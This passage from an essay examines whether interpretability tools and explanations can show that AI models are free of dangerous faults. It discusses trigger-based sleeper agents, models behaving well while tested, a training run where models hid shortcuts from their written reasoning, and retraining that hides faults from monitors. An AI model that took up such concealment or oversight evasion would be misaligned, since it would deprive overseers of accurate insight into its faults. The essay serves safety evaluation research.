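The best evidence that dangerous faults leave traces comes from "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Barez and colleagues report that standard behavioural tests missed this behaviour but that other researchers could detect it from the models' activations. However, these faults were planted, and narrow training can leave traces that a natural fault would not.

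Some faults are gaps in what a network has learned. Suppose the knee network never learned to recognise bone tumours because its training data contained none. For a patient with a tumour, it outputs "no arthritis", its heat map highlights the joint, and its activations are normal. No tool can display a tumour feature that the network doesn't have. The engineer could find the gap more easily by listing the conditions patients might have and testing the network on X-rays of each.

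A fault can also look like ordinary reasoning. Auditors of language models often search for deception, but an agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records because it mistakes them for duplicates isn't deceiving anyone. A description of its activations might include "these files are duplicates", and a reader would have to know that this was false to notice the fault.

Better tools can't do much about either of these problems, but they could help with faults that current methods display badly, such as the blurred background that barely showed up in heat maps.

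### From the tool's report to the model

The impossibility theorem for feature attribution limits what people can infer from some popular attribution scores, but it doesn't cover tools that read activations. Many of those tools have a different weakness, which Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem. For example, a sparse autoencoder stands in for part of the original model, but it may miss some of that part's mechanisms or introduce new ones.

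This matters much more for a clean result than for an alarming one. If researchers find a feature for deception in the stand-in, they can strengthen or suppress it in the original model and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but if they find no such feature, they have nothing to test. Barez and colleagues point out that the researchers could then conclude only that they had not found the mechanism in the stand-in, which does not guarantee that the original model lacks it.

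Even careful work on very small networks can miss part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of how these networks work. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and presented a broader explanation that included them. A safety claim that depended on the 2023 explanation being complete would have been wrong for a reason nobody knew at the time.

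Better tools could fix some of these problems. Barez and colleagues consider it promising to run the model on one input while copying in an internal value from its run on another. Researchers then make the matching change in the stand-in and check that both respond the same way. A mathematical limit on how much the two calculations can differ, given how well the stand-in reconstructs the model's activations, would help even more. Barez and colleagues list this as a direction for future research.

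A tool may also go out of date without warning. If a feature no longer tracks its concept on a new kind of input, a monitor that uses the feature raises no error or alert, just as if nothing were wrong. Developers can detect this by regularly feeding the monitor inputs that should set it off.

### Who would recognise the fault

Recognition is probably the easiest of the four premises to improve, but it often fails today. People shown explanations of a faulty dog-breed classifier didn't reject it unless they had a hint, and an AI auditor that saw a feature related to cheating never tested for cheating.

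Most explanations don't let a reader ask a further question. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explainable-AI systems from 2019 to 2021, which sorted their explanations into seven categories, from basic surface features to systems that interact with users and adapt to them. The interactive kind was the most helpful for understanding a system, but developers used it least. An engineer who sees a bright corner in a heat map could learn much more from a tool that immediately showed the output with that corner removed from the input.

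More capable AI auditors could also read far more explanations than people can, but they would still need to decide which ones are alarming, and labels are unreliable for this. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that selects the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team could have missed a feature that contributed to the deception but had a harmless label.

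### How much of the model anyone has examined

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company's researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He estimated that even a small model may have a billion or more. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features.

Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which researchers report that they found no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. If the other three premises are certain, and a dangerous mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, the effect of such a search can be calculated. Starting from a 20% chance that the model contains a dangerous mechanism, finding none in 30% of the model lowers that chance to 15%. Finding none in 3% lowers it to 19.5%. Researchers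 can lower it further by first searching where such a mechanism is most likely to be, but then the result depends on how well they guessed.

Examining more takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of tool, which traces how features in different layers affect each other, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with nine billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger.

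Most of these tools also read activations, so, like heat maps, they can miss a fault if the chosen inputs don't include its trigger. A tool that reads the weights instead could avoid this problem. Shone and Dunlap built such tools for models with planted behaviours by comparing each neuron in a model with the same neuron before the extra training that planted the behaviour. This works when an auditor has the earlier version and the fault came from the later training. It helps less with a fault that the model learned at the start.

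Barez and colleagues recommend that developers state in the claim itself how much of the model they examined. "No deception circuit exists" should become something like "no deception circuit was found" among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. The narrower claim is much less reassuring, but the evidence can support it.

### When training rewards a clean explanation

All of this assumes that nobody has changed the model to make its explanations look better. Developers can do this by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning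 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same pressure can affect post-hoc explanations, such as heat maps or descriptions of activations. Suppose a company has 100 models, of which 20 are faulty, and its tool detects 13 of the 20 (65%). The company retrains those 13 until the tool no longer flags them. If retraining repairs seven of them and only hides the fault in the other six, 13 faulty models remain, including the seven the tool missed at the start. All 100 models now pass, so the tool detects none of the remaining faults.

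A better tool would catch more faults at first, but it would come under the same pressure if the company trained models to satisfy it. Barez and colleagues describe a possible arms race in which stronger interpretability methods create pressure for models to become harder to inspect. A company can reduce the pressure by keeping at least one method out of training and using it only to measure the result. Even then, if the company repeatedly discards models that fail, it will tend to select models whose faults the method can't detect.

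People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so an auditor shouldn't take a developer's explanations on trust.

### Using a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, developers should use models that people can read directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She warns that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

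The case for using an interpretable model is very strong when a small one can do the task. The explanation is the model, so it can't be unfaithful. Coverage is also much less of a problem, because a person can read every branch of a small decision tree, including those no test input has reached. If one branch checks for a hospital tag, the reader can see that even if only one X-ray in a million has the tag. No post-hoc method offers anything comparable for a large network.

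People can still miss a fault in a model they can read. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's exact formula were sometimes worse at correcting its errors. A model with readable rules may also have inputs that aren't readable. For example, a decision tree that uses the width of the joint space may depend on a neural network to measure it, and the network could make errors that people can't see by reading the tree.

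Readable models can also be less accurate, as they appeared to be in the ventilator study. A hospital would have to weigh the harm from the extra errors against the harm from faults it can't see. Developers have no readable substitute of similar ability for the most capable language models, so Rudin's advice would mean not using those models for high-stakes decisions. That position is coherent, but it doesn't help anyone check the models that people use anyway.

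### Relying on validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam proposed relying instead on rigorous validation, which means testing a system thoroughly on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere. Even a perfect explanation of how a model reached an output may not settle whether a doctor should accept it.

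Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on AI systems that support clinical decisions, describes a similar argument that health professionals care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about understanding how that source produced it. The paper also warns that clinicians may mistake the correlations in an explanation for causes.

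Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, develop this idea into protocols for experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, practical dependence on a system that has performed consistently. Explanations can easily increase trust without giving anyone a better reason to rely on the system. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes a case where this is a particular danger. When a model has become unstable in use, developers often turn to explanations to restore confidence, but the explanations can be unstable too, and then they add to the uncertainty.

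Validation measures what a hospital cares about, so it should carry more weight than explanations in most decisions about medical AI. But ruling out rare harm this way is slow. To be 95% confident that a network makes a dangerous error in fewer than one patient in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 patients with no such error, and it might have to start again after an update. The result also applies only to patients like those in the test, and two sets of data can contain the same shortcut, as happened with the COVID-19 detectors. An explanation can sometimes reveal that shortcut from a few images. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for finding faults.

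### A defence of imperfect explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies to these critics. Its central argument is that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors often give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgements.

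Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted parts of the image than when they saw only its output. Those who saw the highlights were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This is better than most results for heat maps, possibly because a radiologist can quickly check a highlighted lesion.

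Hatherley and colleagues cite another study in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed, which is the kind of understanding an engineer needs to choose a test. They also suggest combining explanations with information about who built a system, how its developers tried to avoid bias and where it is known to fail, so that doctors have more evidence to justify a decision.

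Some defenders of AI explanations ask why critics hold them to a higher standard than human explanations, which are often biased and can also encourage overconfidence. The question is fair for a tool that advises a doctor, but hospitals don't rely on a surgeon's explanations alone either, and also require exams, supervised practice and a record of results.

Hatherley and colleagues give an example in a footnote that shows why an unfaithful explanation can't replace these. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. The budget may be a good reason to reject it. But the manager would still say no if more money became available, so anyone who relied on the stated reason would make a wrong prediction. A safety check has to support this kind of prediction, about what a system will do when circumstances change.

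Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, the idea that the opacity of AI is a single problem with a single solution. They also want careful training for clinicians and continued monitoring of systems in use. They disagree with the critics about how much explanations add to other evidence, but both sides agree that explanations can't replace it.

### A brain scan for language models

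Amodei comes closest to defending a stand-alone check, although he describes it as a hope for the future. His argument starts from the weakness of behavioural tests, since a deceptive model can behave well while people watch. He compares such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is not a method anyone would rely on.

He hopes that interpretability will become "a true 'MRI for AI'", a scan with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on this happening within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Such a scan could reveal a hidden tendency before the model acted on it, which neither validation nor human review could do.

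Even this scan would find only "most" problems, so a clean result would leave some risk. Amodei also expects developers to use it with other methods, scanning a model, training it further to fix the problem and scanning it again. That cycle is sensible if the training addresses the cause of the problem. If developers just train the model until the scan is clean, they could repeat Google's accident with a different kind of explanation.

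Anthropic's interpretability team now describes a more modest role for its tools. Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. So as of December 2026, the people who built some of the best tools would not use them as the main safety check, let alone the only one. Amodei's forecast could still prove correct, since its earliest deadline is 2030.

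Some interpretability researchers doubt that these tools will ever be highly reliable for very capable models. They argue that networks contain many messy special-purpose rules alongside their clearer mechanisms, and that nobody knows how much of a model a person must understand to rule out deception. If high reliability means missing only one dangerous fault in a thousand, each of the four steps would have to work about 99.97% of the time. These researchers still want to use the tools, because even a weak check is useful if it catches faults that other checks miss. Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend interpretability as one part of a defence in depth.

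They also argue that spending a lot of money and time on interpretability could delay safeguards that would reduce risk sooner, and that waiting for a complete understanding of a model could delay its benefits indefinitely. They would generally let developers release AI services that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for areas such as high-stakes decisions.

### Other checks cannot prove absence either

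It would be unfair to reject explanations for failing to prove that a model is safe if the alternatives can't prove it either. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost its perfect record in Anthropic's behavioural tests when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested.

In another example, Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a language model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. These methods lower a model's score on questions about the hazardous subject, so a behavioural test suggests that they work. But most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining individual neurons helped to show how. Hidden knowledge may reappear in circumstances that the test didn't include.

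Monitoring a model in use has similar limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Reading a model's written reasoning is one example. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

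Combining many kinds of evidence doesn't guarantee a strong case either. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

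METR's reasoning shows that when no check can rule out a fault, a safety claim can still be supported by limits on what the model can do. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters less whether a tool would have detected the plan. The knee network is safer for the same reason when it can only advise a doctor and can't book an operation. But this support weakens as models improve, so a developer relying on it has to retest capabilities with each new model. By the time those tests show that a model could do serious harm, the developer needs much better evidence about the model's intentions.
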